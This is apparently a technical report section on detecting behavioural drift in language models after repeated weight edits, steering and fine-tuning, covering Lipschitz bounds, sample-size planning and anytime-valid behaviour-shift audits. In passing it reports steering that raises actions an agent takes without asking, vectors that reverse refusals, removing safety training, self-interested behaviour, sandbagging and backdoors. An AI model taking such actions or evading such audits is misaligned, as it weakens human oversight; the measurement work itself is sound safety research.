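The largest observed slope is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant, because an untested input might be more sensitive. Softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, is a rare case where researchers know the exact constant. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that it is 0.5. When the researchers perturbed attention scores in GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B, the largest slopes on one set of prompts were 0.4999 and 0.4995. Sampling came very close to the true constant there, but softmax is a simple function, and the researchers needed the proof to know how close the samples were.

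Average slopes can greatly understate the worst case. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) measured how much the value of the rest of a text changes when the next-token probabilities shift slightly. A straight line fitted to all the data had a slope of 0.04, but the 95th percentile of the individual ratios was 1.5, nearly forty times as steep. The entries in a cross-effect matrix are averages over prompts and can hide similar variation, so a team should also look at the prompts with the steepest slopes.

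#### Thresholds

A slope measured at low steering strength may not hold at higher strength. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove for a simplified language model that the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as the steering coefficient grows. Most individual tokens become more likely up to some coefficient and then less likely. The proof treats a concept as a fixed set of tokens, which is unrealistic, but tests on eleven language models supported its predictions.

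Suppose the probability of the unwanted behaviour is 1/(1 + e^(5−α)). Without steering (α = 0), it is 0.7%, and its slope is also about 0.7 percentage points per unit of α. Extending that line to α = 5 predicts 4%, but the actual value is 50%. The true Lipschitz constant of this curve is 0.25, the slope at its steepest point. It gives a valid upper bound at α = 5, but that bound is more than 100%.

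Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, found more abrupt changes in behaviour in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model working as an agent. In each of 50 scenarios, the model could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. At a coefficient of 2, a vector for autonomy raised the number of actions the model took without asking from 0.3 to 2.1 per scenario. Above 5, the model stopped using tools altogether, whereas extending the earlier increase linearly would give 5.7 actions at a coefficient of 6.

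Another vector was meant to make the model use tools more eagerly. At a coefficient of 2, it instead raised the share of scenarios without a tool call from 38% to 58%. At 3, that share fell to 26%, and the model made 4.3 calls per scenario, up from 1.3 without steering. A team that extrapolated from tests at 0 and 2 would have got the sign of the effect at 3 wrong. The vectors' lengths didn't predict where these breaks occurred, so Yap concludes that a vector's direction matters as well as its size.

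Ong and colleagues found only mild curvature in their data. Deviations from a straight line were statistically significant in 12 to 23% of cases, compared with about 5% expected by chance. But they chose coefficient ranges that avoided degenerate text, which would have kept them away from abrupt changes like these.

#### Curvature

Curvature, the rate at which a slope changes, determines how far a team can trust the slope before measuring again. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured curvature for steering vectors. Their loss was the negative log probability of a word that would open the desired reply, such as "I" for "I can't help with that". They estimated how strongly this loss curves when the steering vector changes in each direction, which gives a matrix of second derivatives called the steering Hessian.

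In each of 36 combinations of model, task and layer, the largest estimated curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest. The error of a straight-line prediction grows with the curvature times the square of the step length. For the same error, a step in the most curved direction could therefore be only 1/7 to 1/61 as long as a step in the least curved direction.

The fifteen sharpest directions made up just 1 to 5% of the squared length of ordinary mean-difference vectors. Azizi and colleagues report that steering with only the part of the vector along these directions reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 cases, favouring the wrong word on 53 to 100% of inputs. But in most cases random directions also favoured the wrong word on 60 to 86% of inputs, so only the figures near the top of the range are striking.

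Removing the sharp part gives better evidence. On Qwen2.5-7B, a vector meant to strengthen refusals of harmful requests lowered the refusal rate from 78% to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer. With the sharp part removed, the vector raised the rate to between 88% and 98%. The two vectors had a cosine above 0.97 and nearly equal lengths. Since such similar vectors can have opposite effects, a team can't judge how much it has intervened from the coefficient and the length alone. Azizi and colleagues' whole procedure takes less than two minutes per layer on one graphics card, so a team can quickly check a vector before leaving it on permanently.

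#### Changes that stay hidden

A side effect can also be absent from every test and appear later, when something else changes. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, trace this to activations unlike any that the model produces by itself. They compared natural activations with those altered by three common methods, including adding a mean difference, and found that all three pushed activations outside the natural range. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a part of the network that is normally inactive.

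They built a tiny network that sorts inputs into classes A, B and C and picks the class with the highest score. One intervention adds a mean-difference vector to turn a B into an A. It succeeds, but it also activates a unit that no natural input activates, and this unit raises the score for C. Their example then varies a number that comes from the context. Treating an increase of 0.8 in that number as a second intervention gives these scores:

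| Interventions | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.25 | −1 | B |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 | A (it wins ties) |
| Context increase | 0 | 0.25 | −0.2 | B |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3 | C |

The first intervention passes its test and the second, on its own, does not change the chosen class, but together they produce class C, which neither produced alone. The scores for C add up exactly (−1 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3), but the effects on the final choice do not, because that choice depends on a threshold. A language model makes such choices at every token, so a team that records probabilities as well as finished replies is more likely to see a change build up before it crosses a threshold.

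Grant and colleagues have no reliable way to distinguish harmful from harmless divergence, and testing every context is impossible. They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural range and testing the intervention in different contexts.

### What a constant allows over many changes

If a team had a trustworthy constant, it could limit the drift from any number of changes. Let δ_t be the change made by intervention t, written as one long vector. For weight edits it contains the entries of ΔW, and for steering vectors that are on together it is α_t v_t. If a behaviour score has constant L over the whole range, then after n changes

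|drift| ≤ L · ‖δ₁ + … + δ_n‖ ≤ L · (‖δ₁‖ + … + ‖δ_n‖).

The first step applies the definition of L to the distance between the current model and the baseline. The second holds because a path is at least as long as the distance between its endpoints.

With L = 1 and 400 changes of size 0.01, the path has length 4. If all the changes point in the same direction, the model ends up at distance 4 from the baseline and the bound allows a drift of 4, which doesn't constrain a score that runs from 0 to 1. If the changes are mutually orthogonal, their squared lengths add, so the distance is √400 · 0.01 = 0.2 and the score can drift by at most 20 percentage points.

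Real changes will probably fall between these extremes. If any two of them have cosine c, the squared distance is n · 0.01² · (1 + (n − 1)c):

| Cosine between changes | Distance from baseline after 400 changes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.2 |

Even a cosine of 0.01 more than doubles the distance. The part that the changes have in common grows in proportion to their number, while the rest grows only with the square root of that number, so the common part dominates in a long enough series. This could explain why thousands of unrelated edits left Mistral-7B with a tendency to give verdicts.

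For weight edits, a team can check this without running the model. It adds up the sizes of all the edits, measures the distance between the current and original matrices, and divides the distance by the sum. A ratio near 1 means the edits point in nearly the same direction. For 400 orthogonal edits of equal size, the ratio is 0.05.

The weak point is L, whose true value is unknown and whose measured value may be too low. L may also change as the model's weights change. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated the sensitivity of 100 altered versions of a model at each of several distances from the original weights, using 1,000 pairs of inputs. Both the average and the largest estimate rose gradually with distance. Edits can also grow, as the norm-feedback recursion for MEMIT showed. A cumulative figure based on a measured slope is therefore an estimate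 to update every few cycles, not a guarantee.

### Three propositions about drift

Sahoo and colleagues, who proposed the Goal Drift Index, go further and use Lipschitz constants to argue that drift stays under control as a model improves its answers over many cycles. Their argument has three steps, and the last two fail.

The first proposition is that similar replies get similar drift scores. If each part of the index has its own constant, the whole index has a constant equal to their weighted average. This is nearly right, but the part that compares vocabulary has no finite constant, because its slope grows without limit as a word's frequency approaches zero. The slope stays modest for replies of limited length, so the exception matters little in practice. More importantly, the proposition is about the index, not the model. It even guarantees that the score will barely change when a reply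 changes by a single decisive word.

The second proposition links drift to quality. Let q_c be the change in quality in cycle c, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Sahoo and colleagues assume that drift changes by at most L · |q_c| per cycle, so that after C cycles

drift ≤ initial drift + L · (|q₁| + … + |q_C|).

They then estimate the expected sum as μC plus a term of order σ√C, and conclude that drift grows only with the square root of the number of cycles, C, when quality does not change on average (μ = 0).

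That is a mistake, because square-root growth applies to a sum in which rises and falls cancel, and absolute values can't cancel. For normally distributed changes with mean zero, the average of |q_c| is about 0.8σ, so the sum grows in direct proportion to C. With σ = 0.05 and 100 cycles, the sum is about 4. The square-root formula gives 0.5, which is the typical size of the net change in quality. With L = 1, the correct bound is again too large to restrict a drift score that already lies between 0 and 1.

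The assumption behind the bound is also doubtful. It implies that drift can't change in a cycle unless quality does, but an assistant can raise the index by rewriting a paragraph as a list of equal quality. The reported results also cast doubt on the assumption. Over all 189 tasks, quality rose by 0.088 on average, while the mean index was 0.335. If drift starts at zero, either L is at least 3.8, or quality went up and down so much that its total movement was several times the net gain. For the truthfulness tasks, quality rose by 0.026 and the mean index was 0.354, a ratio of almost 14.

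In the third proposition, expected drift follows the rule

next drift ≈ L · current drift + L · μ,

which settles at Lμ/(1 − L) if L is below 1. Sahoo and colleagues call this the contractive regime. But they assume the rule and don't derive it. Their second proposition would give "current drift + L · |q_c|", in which all of the existing drift survives into the next cycle. In the third, L suddenly has two jobs. It converts quality into drift, and it also sets how much of the old drift remains.

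Those are different quantities, so the rule's prediction depends on the units chosen. If L is 2 when quality runs from 0 to 1, the rule predicts that drift grows without limit. Measuring the same quality in per cent makes any change in it numerically 100 times as large, so L becomes 0.02 and the rule predicts that drift settles down, even though the model is the same.

### What would make drift level off

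Drift levels off if each cycle removes part of the drift that is already there. In the simplest case

D_(t+1) = ρ · D_t + c,

where D_t is the drift after cycle t, c is what each cycle adds, and ρ is the share of existing drift that survives. Since ρ compares drift with drift, the units cancel. If ρ lies between −1 and 1, the rule is a contraction: two models with different amounts of drift get closer by the factor |ρ| in every cycle, and both settle at c/(1 − ρ). With c = 1 point per cycle, the drift in points is:

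| Cycles | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 20 | 33.1 |

The support assistant from the background section follows the middle column. There is no obvious reason to expect weight edits to follow the first column, because each edit adds to the earlier ones and nothing pulls the matrix back toward W_0. An edited model would need some active correction to get ρ below 1. The norm-feedback recursion has the form of the last column, with a factor above 1.

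Conversations are different, because the original instructions stay in the context and can keep pulling the model back. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, studied models that had to keep rewriting a passage in a formal style over eight turns, while the user pushed for an increasingly informal one. Nobody edited or steered the models. The researchers measured drift as the difference between a model's token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1 with the original goal in view. In some runs they repeated the instructions partway through. They then fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next,

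D_(t+1) − D_t = a + b · D_t,

so ρ is 1 + b and the estimated equilibrium is −a/b.

| Model | Reminders | b | ρ | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

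Drift contracts toward an equilibrium only if b lies between −2 and 0, but Dongre and colleagues treat any negative b as a restoring force. In the last row, b is outside this range. Starting from a drift of 20, the fitted line predicts 14, 23, 10 and 28, swinging farther from the equilibrium each time. The model surely didn't behave like that. More likely, a single line can't describe a conversation in which a reminder suddenly lowers the drift at fixed turns.

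When ρ is near zero, the model may be correcting nearly all of its drift within one turn, or the drift may be fluctuating at random around a constant level. In the second case, an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one, so the fitted b comes out near −1 without any correcting force. Eight turns give only seven changes to fit, so the two explanations can hardly be distinguished. Drift did stay within a limited range, and reminders lowered its average by 6 to 12% in a second set of conversations, which simulated customer service. In the table, though, the equilibrium for Llama-3.1-70B is slightly higher with reminders than without.

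The paper's theoretical bound also fails when reminders are strong. It limits the distance from equilibrium to a term that shrinks with every turn plus (ε − δ)/(1 − λ), where ε is the largest random disturbance, δ is the average strength of the reminders and λ is a contraction factor. When δ exceeds ε, the limit eventually becomes negative, which is impossible for a distance.

A team can test for contraction more directly by making the same changes to two versions of its model that have drifted by different amounts. Suppose version 0 answers "I don't know" to 90% of the unanswerable questions and version 10 to 80%. The team makes the next five changes to a copy of each and measures the gap again. If the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 6, some of the old drift has faded, and ρ is about 0.6 for that batch of five. If it stays at 10, side effects add up, and if it widens to 13, they compound.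 For weight edits, the team should run the editing method separately on each copy, as in normal use, instead of applying the same ΔW to both.

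## How many prompts and cycles a reliable estimate needs

The number of prompts and cycles a team needs depends on how small a drift it wants to detect and how noisy its scores are. For example, a gap that shrinks from 10 points to 6 suggests that drift is fading only if the scores are accurate enough to distinguish those two values. Noise and the size of drift worth detecting both vary between models and behaviours, so no single number guarantees a reliable estimate, but a team can calculate its own from a rough estimate of the noise.

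The noise comes from two sources. Measurement noise is the error from testing on a limited set of prompts and from the randomness of the model's replies. Process noise is real variation in how far each intervention moves the model. For example, one price correction may make the support assistant slightly worse at admitting ignorance, and the next may make no difference. Testing on more prompts reduces measurement noise but not process noise, which averages out only over more interventions.

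### Prompts per cycle

Suppose a team gives the same n prompts to two versions of a model and averages the differences between the scores. The standard error of this average is SD/√n, where SD is the standard deviation of the differences across prompts. By convention, a change is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which produces a false alarm in 5% of comparisons between identical models. If the true change were exactly 1.96 standard errors, random error would push the measured one below the line half the time. To detect a change 80% of the time, the true value has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Solving for n gives

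n = (2.8 / d)²,

where d is the true change divided by SD. A team that would rather detect 90% of such changes needs about a third more prompts.

Sahoo and colleagues used 63 tasks of each type, which they justify with a power analysis for an effect of 0.3 standard deviations at 80% power. But reaching that power takes about 87 tasks with a two-sided test, or 69 with a one-sided test, which checks for a change in one direction only. With 63 tasks, a two-sided test has about a 66% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations and an 80% chance of detecting one of 0.35.

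Most teams think in percentage points rather than standard deviations. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found a rule of thumb for converting one to the other. If a model succeeds on a share p of the prompts, the SD of the differences is usually close to √(p(1 − p)). For the support assistant, which starts at 90%, that is 0.3:

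| Change to detect | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 71 |
| 5 points | about 280 |
| 2 points | about 1,800 |
| 1 point | about 7,100 |

The rule is based on pairs of different models. Two versions of the same model may agree more often, so the team should replace 0.3 with the value from its own tests once it has one.

In the example with twenty changes, each change lowered the assistant's score by one point. Detecting a single one-point drop takes 7,100 unanswerable questions, which few teams will write, but 71 are enough to detect the total drop after ten changes. This is another reason to compare every version with version 0.

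Rare behaviours are harder to track. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misbehaviour rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

### More information from the same prompts

Good prompts take work to write, but the model can answer each one many times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a version of the formula for prompts that each model answers K times:

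n = 2.8² · (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ².

Here δ is the change to detect, and σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each version's answers to the same prompt vary. ω² is the variance across prompts of the true difference between the versions, and repeated answers don't reduce it. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable change from 13.2 to 7.5 points, and unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6.

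For two versions of the same model, ω² may be small. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 programming tasks. With one answer per task, the part of the standard error that averaging more answers can't remove was about a sixth of the part that it can. A team that averaged 36 answers per task could therefore detect effects about a quarter as large.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 as a way to remove randomness without sampling many answers per question. For example, if the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions, a single answer at a temperature of 1 has a variance of 1/4, and averaging many answers to each question removes two thirds of it. At a temperature of 0, the model always gets the questions right on which its chance was above one half and always gets the others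 wrong, so the variance is still 1/4 and averaging removes none of it.

A model that fails on one wording of a question will often fail on the others, so six rewordings don't count as six independent prompts either. In Kaplan's data, this correlation multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. Miller found a stronger effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent, so the 9,622 questions held about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. A team can account for this by averaging the scores within each group of related prompts and treating each average as one observation.

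Kaplan's test has 30 questions on self-interested behaviour, each in six wordings. It could detect a drift of about 3 points in a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time, but in a model that did so 63% of the time, the drift had to reach 8 to 11 points. Halving the smallest detectable drift would take four times as many questions. A better judge would help much less, because the judge caused only 2 to 16% of the variability.

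If a test finds no significant change, the team should report how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan could rule out a drift of more than 3 points in one comparison, but in others he could not rule out a drift of 5 points.

All these formulas assume that the average score follows a bell curve. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) makes a good case that this assumption is unreliable below a few hundred prompts. Bootstrapping, which recalculates the score on random resamples of the data, also does poorly on small sets, while Bayesian intervals do better. The table's figure of 71 prompts is therefore only a planning estimate. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, can check such an estimate by simulation.

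### How many cycles it takes to see a steady drift

A long series of scores can reveal a drift that is too small to see from one version to the next. Suppose the true drift is b per cycle, and each score has independent measurement noise with standard deviation s. If the team fits a straight line to C equally spaced scores, the standard error of its slope is

SE = s · √(12 / (C(C² − 1))).

*A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends* (Gerrodette, 1987) uses this relationship to plan wildlife surveys. Doubling the number of cycles reduces the error to about a third of its original size, while doubling the prompts per cycle reduces it only to about 70%.

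The Goal Drift Index provides a plausible value for s. Sahoo and colleagues report 95% intervals of about ±0.042 around the measured index, which corresponds to an s of 0.021. They computed these intervals by resampling the words and embeddings of existing replies, so newly written replies might vary more.

A rise of 0.01 per cycle in the index is reliably detectable only if 2.8 standard errors come to no more than 0.01. They come to 0.011 with seven cycles and 0.009 with eight, so eight cycles are enough. With three cycles they come to 0.042, so only a drift of at least 0.042 per cycle is reliably detectable, which is fast enough to reach the 0.44 threshold in about ten cycles.

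This calculation assumes a straight-line trend, and the index didn't follow one. Sahoo and colleagues fitted a line to each of their 189 tasks and found an average slope of 0.0509. But 121 of the lines were flat or falling, so the other 68 must have averaged at least 0.14, and the overall average describes neither group well. If 0.14 is a rate per cycle, it would take a task from zero past the threshold in four cycles and could not have continued for 20.

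The calculation also assumes that the team knows s. If the team has to estimate s from the scatter of the same few scores around the line, the estimate may be too low by chance. Gerrodette (1991), in *Models for Power of Detecting Trends*, recommends then using Student's t distribution with C − 2 degrees of freedom. With eight cycles, a slope has to exceed 2.45 standard errors to be significant, instead of 1.96, so the team needs nine cycles rather than eight. With three cycles, it has to exceed 12.7 standard errors, and the smallest slope the team can reliably detect rises from 0.042 to about 0.24. Repeated tests of an unchanged version avoid most of this loss of power because they provide a separate estimate of s.

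Using the same prompts in every cycle can also make a trend look more certain than it is. The scores may follow a line closely because the model drifts on those prompts, even if it does not drift on customers' questions in general. Wang makes the same point about training curves, which show the randomness in a model's answers but not in the choice of questions. Ong and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating the standard error from the spread of slopes across prompts. They would need about 384 prompts to detect side effects half as large as those they could detect with 96.

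### When the interventions themselves vary

The slope formula treats every intervention as moving the model by the same amount. Suppose instead that the movement per cycle has a mean of b and a standard deviation of g. Each version starts from the last, so the random parts accumulate into a random walk, whose typical size after C cycles is g√C. Even with perfect measurement, the average drift per cycle has a standard error of g/√C, and the team needs

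C = (2.8 · g / b)².

With b = 0.01 and g = 0.03, a reliable estimate needs about 71 cycles. After eight cycles, the steady part of the drift is 0.08 and the random part is typically about 0.085, too close in size to tell apart. After 71 cycles, they are 0.71 and about 0.25. Measurement noise of 0.021 raises the requirement to 72 cycles, so even an unlimited number of prompts would reduce it by only one cycle.

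After any cycle, a team can tell whether its model has drifted by testing it on a large enough set of prompts, because the question concerns only that one model. The team needs the 71 cycles to find out whether this kind of intervention tends to push the model in one direction, which it must know to predict the effect of the next fifty cycles.

Ordinary regression doesn't account for process noise, so it can show a trend where there is none. If the scores are a pure random walk, a regression on twenty of them gives a standard error only about a fifth of the true one. Humbert, Mills and colleagues (2009), in *A better way to estimate population trends*, simulated animal populations and found that regression intervals were too narrow even when process noise had only a tenth of the variance of measurement noise. Longer series made the problem worse. The researchers recommend a state-space model,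 which estimates both kinds of noise together and, in their simulations, gave roughly correct intervals from as few as ten time points.

Their model also worked well when about half the yearly counts were missing. They suggest that researchers can skip some years and spend the effort on more accurate counts or a longer series. Similarly, when process noise dominates, testing after every fifth intervention gives almost as much information about the trend as testing after each one, but the team may discover a problem later. In one of Gerrodette's examples, surveying sea otters every three years instead of every year halved the number of surveys needed to detect a 5% annual increase. But detection took nine years instead of seven, and the population had grown by 55% rather than 41% by then.

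### Telling the two kinds of noise apart

A team can measure the first kind of noise by testing an unchanged model several times. Kaplan tested every model twice, and the two results typically differed by about 3 points. The scores of one unchanged model also varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. The repeated tests should therefore vary everything that might change between real cycles, such as which server the model runs on after a restart.

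Measuring process noise requires repeating the interventions. The team makes several copies of version 0, applies the same kind of changes to each in a different order and compares the final scores. If S is the standard deviation of these scores after C cycles, then

g = √((S² − s²) / C).

With s = 0.021 and S = 0.097 after ten cycles, for example, g is 0.03.

Rerunning the edits in the same order may show no variation. Anand points out that MEMIT and AlphaEdit calculate their updates without randomness, so they produce the same model every time. He therefore reordered his 1,000 edits. On Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT raised the average error rate in his document test by 10.2 points with one order and 10.7 with another. On Mistral-7B, the cautiously tuned adapter raised it by 4.7, 9.0 or 14.9 points, depending on the order.

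The standard deviation of those last three results is about 5 points, but three runs are too few to estimate it well. If the results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 3 to 32 points. For this reason, Anand doesn't report an average for Mistral. *FisherEdit* (2026) found much less variation after reshuffling the edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Over three runs, the standard deviations for two editors were between 0.1 and 0.75 points, though the tests covered only the edited facts and closely related ones.

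Changing the order of the edits can't reveal all the process noise. If side effects simply added up, every order would give the same total, however much the individual edits differed. Some copies of the model should therefore receive different edits from the same pool.

The choice of editor can also reduce process noise. When Liu and colleagues tested different edit orders, AlphaEdit's best and worst scores after 1,500 edits differed by 28 points. Rescaling the new values to a fixed length reduced this gap to less than 3 points.

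A team that can't afford extra copies can get a rough estimate from one long series. Measurement noise affects the difference between two scores equally, however far apart they are, but process noise grows with the number of cycles between them. After subtracting the average trend, the variance of the difference between scores k cycles apart is

2s² + k · g².

On a plot of this variance against k, the intercept gives s and the slope gives g. *Boreal forests are heading for an open state* separates the two in a similar way, using changes in tree cover over one to ten years. With only ten or twenty cycles, a team would have few independent gaps to compare, so the estimates of s and g would be crude.

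### What a calibration on 18 tasks can support

Sahoo and colleagues set the weights and threshold of the Goal Drift Index using 18 tasks with three cycles each, or 54 observations (elsewhere the paper says six tasks). This is enough to check that the procedure works and to roughly estimate the noise. If every task drifted at the same rate, averaging over all 18 would lower the smallest detectable slope from 0.042 to 0.01. More tasks help because each has its own series of drafts, and so its own random path. Adding prompts for an edited model doesn't help in the same way, because they all test the same weights and share a single path.

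The calibration is too small to support a precise threshold. The three observations from each task are related, so the number of independent cases is closer to 18 than to 54, with only six for each type of task. If six of the 18 tasks had drifted, a threshold that catches only 61% of drifting tasks would still catch all six one time in twenty. Sahoo and colleagues also chose the threshold with the best F₁ score on these same tasks, so it will probably do worse on new ones. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* notes that the usual error formulas don't apply to F₁ because it isn't a simple average.

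Three cycles are also too few to learn about long-run drift. In the main experiment, the index did not level off until the third to fifth cycle, so the calibration mostly covers the early rise.

### Rare failures and abrupt breaks

A trend line is of little use for failures that are rare and sudden. Suppose a team has completed 30 cycles without a collapse. If the cycles are independent and each has a probability p of collapse, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰. That is 5% when p is 9.5%, so the result is still compatible with a risk of almost 10% per cycle. At a risk of 10%, the team would have only a 12% chance of completing the next 20 cycles without a collapse.

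This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of failure-free cycles. To rule out a risk above 1%, the team would need about 300 cycles without a failure. The same calculation works for prompts. If the assistant doesn't promise a forbidden refund in 300 independent test conversations, it might still do so in up to 1% of such conversations.

This limit assumes that the risk stays constant, but the risk rises where damage accumulates. For example, extrapolating linearly from MEMIT's good early scores would not have predicted its collapse. A disabling edit, which can ruin even a fresh copy of a model, can occur without any earlier decline.

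A smooth record can also mean that the test is hiding the change. Kaplan fine-tuned separate copies of a reasoning model on medical advice, with a different share of harmful advice for each copy. He then measured how much less often each copy gave the desired answer on his self-interest questions than a copy trained only on good advice:

| Harmful share of training data | Drop with reasoning on | Drop with reasoning off |
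|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 points | 5 points |
| 50% | 1 point | 15 points |
| 75% | 1 point | 30 points |
| 90% | 9 points | 36 points |

With reasoning on, the first three results show no sign of the drop at 90%, and more repetitions of that test would not have helped much. Testing the same copies with reasoning off revealed the problem early, because the change was large and steady. For edited models, the size of the changed matrix could serve as a similar early warning.

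### Required cycles

The table shows how many cycles a team needs for an 80% chance of detecting a steady drift in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The second and third columns assume measurement noise of 0.021, the fourth assumes half that, and all three assume no process noise. The last column assumes process noise of 0.03 and perfect measurement. All the figures assume a single trend test after the last cycle. A team that tests after every cycle has more chances of a false alarm, so it needs a stricter rule.

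| Drift per cycle | Noise known | Noise estimated from the same scores | Noise known, four times the prompts | Process noise of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 71 |
| 0.005 | 12 | 13 | 8 | 283 |

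## Testing after every change and deciding when to stop

A team that maintains a deployed model has to decide after every change whether to continue, so it can't wait for a single test at the end. If the model's behaviour hasn't changed and the team runs twenty independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Adding each new batch of results to the old ones and testing the total means the tests share data, which lowers the chance of at least one false positive to about 25% after twenty tests. That chance keeps rising with further tests. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who never stops testing is certain to get a significant result eventually, even when there is no effect.

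The risk of accepting a harmful change accumulates in the same way. If each harmful update has a probability η of passing its test, the chance that at least one of G such updates passes is 1 − (1 − η)^G (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026, *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*). With η at 5% and twenty harmful updates, that chance is again 64%.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With twenty tests, each runs at the 0.25% level, which takes about 1.9 times as many prompts for the same power. The team also has to know in advance how many changes it will make. Sun and colleagues avoid this by giving update r a share of 6/(π²r²) of the total. These shares never add up to more than 1, however many updates follow. Of the 5%, the first update gets 3% and the tenth gets 0.03%.

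### Betting against "nothing has changed"

An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below the stated level however often the team looks at the results and whenever it stops. The test can be treated as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The team starts with 1 unit of play money and stakes part of it before each new result. If the claim is true, the bets are at best fair, so the team can't expect to end up with more than 1 unit. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 units to at most 1 in 20. The team can check its total after every prompt and raise the alarm when it reaches 20 units.

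Suppose the support team gives version 0 and the current version the same unanswerable questions and keeps only the cases where exactly one version responds that it doesn't know. If the changes have done no harm, the current version should be the worse one in at most half of these cases. The team starts with 1 unit of money and, for each case, bets half of what it has that the current version is worse. A correct bet multiplies its money by 1.5 and a wrong one by 0.5. Six correct bets and two wrong ones leave the team with 2.8 units, while eight correct bets in a row bring it to 25.6 and set off the alarm.

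If the current version is in fact worse in 75% of the disagreements, the team needs roughly 23 disagreements to detect the drop. If the versions disagree on 8% of the questions, that takes about 290 questions, and the drop is four percentage points. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) builds a full testing method on the same principle, with people labelling replies only where the old and new versions disagree.

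### The behaviour-shift audit

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, turned the betting idea into a test for any behaviour that a program can score. It needs only the replies of the two versions, not their weights:

1. Send the same prompt to the baseline model and the current one.
2. Score both replies between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. Call the scores b and b′.
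3. Put both scores through a small neural network φ, trained on the earlier scores to tell the two models apart.
4. Multiply the wealth by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε, where ε is the tolerated difference.
5. If the wealth has reached 20, stop and report a change. Otherwise, train φ on the new scores as well and take the next prompt.

The tolerance works because Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network can achieve. If the true distance is at most ε, the expected multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never more than 1, so the bets don't favour the team. Setting ε = 0 tests for any change at all.

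To test the audit, researchers fine-tuned the safety training out of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, saving ten versions of each during the process. With up to 2,000 prompts, the audit detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and larger changes took fewer prompts. When both sets of replies came from the same model, it raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time. In another experiment, it distinguished Llama3-8B from a much better translation model in nearly all runs after 100 samples. A few hundred prompts are therefore enough to detect clear changes, but not every small one.

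The choice of ε matters. In one test, Richter and colleagues set it to the distance between Llama3-8B and the same model with different sampling settings, so that the audit would not flag differences of that size. The audit still flagged all five copies they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. The most toxic of these, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less.

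The audit detects both harmful and beneficial changes in behaviour. It isn't designed to find very isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a rare phrase activates. It also needs a scoring function, which is hard to build for deception or deliberate underperformance. Testing several behaviours for any change is straightforward, but Richter and colleagues left open how to set a tolerance for several at once. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) addresses the related problem of combining evidence from several streams of results.

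An audit that hasn't detected a change may have too little data to detect one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) used a betting test to catch services that secretly send some requests to a different model. The test stopped after about 28 queries on average when the substitute was a different size of the same model, and after about 68 when it was an unrelated model. When only the temperature differed, the test detected the difference within 200 queries in less than 1% of runs.

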